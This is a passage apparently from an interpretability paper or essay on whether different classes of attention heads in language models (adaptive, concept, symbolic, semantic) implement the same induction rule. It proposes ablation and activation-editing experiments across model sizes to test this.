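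An intermediate definition would require an earlier head to record what came before each item, and a later head to match the current item against that record and pass on what follows. Adaptive heads meet this definition on present evidence. Concept heads may meet it, but their attention pattern alone does not show that they match against a record of the preceding word. Symbolic heads partly fit it, but they pass on a role that retrieval heads must turn into an answer. Semantic heads do not meet it because they don't require such a match.

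The single-family reading helps the continuity argument less than it seems to, because the prefix-matching score mainly detects the members of the family that copy tokens. A similar score at every model size therefore shows little about whether concept or symbolic heads exist in small models, or how much they contribute in large ones.

### Testing the two readings

If the same heads copy random tokens and translate, ablating the heads used for either task should impair both. If the heads are separate, each ablation should affect only its own task. Feucht and colleagues in effect ran this test, and the result in Llama-2-7B counts against the stricter form of the 2022 hypothesis. Results in OLMo and Pythia are mixed, so the answer may depend on the model.

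The test would be better evidence about continuity if researchers repeated it in models of several sizes trained on the same data, with controls like Yin and Steinhardt's and tasks that even the smallest model can do. If the two kinds of work depended on the same heads in small models but on different heads in large ones, the prefix-matching score could miss that change. If the separation looked the same at every size, the models might share two mechanisms instead of one.

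Ablation cannot settle whether separate heads follow the same rule, since deleting one of two identical copies of a program leaves the other working. To test for a shared rule, researchers could alter the information that a head is supposed to match against. In the translation example, they would make the information stored at "schläft" indicate a different preceding word, while leaving "schläft" itself intact. A concept head that works like an induction head should then stop attending to "schläft" when the English text reaches "dog". If its attention did not change, it would be finding the word in some other way.
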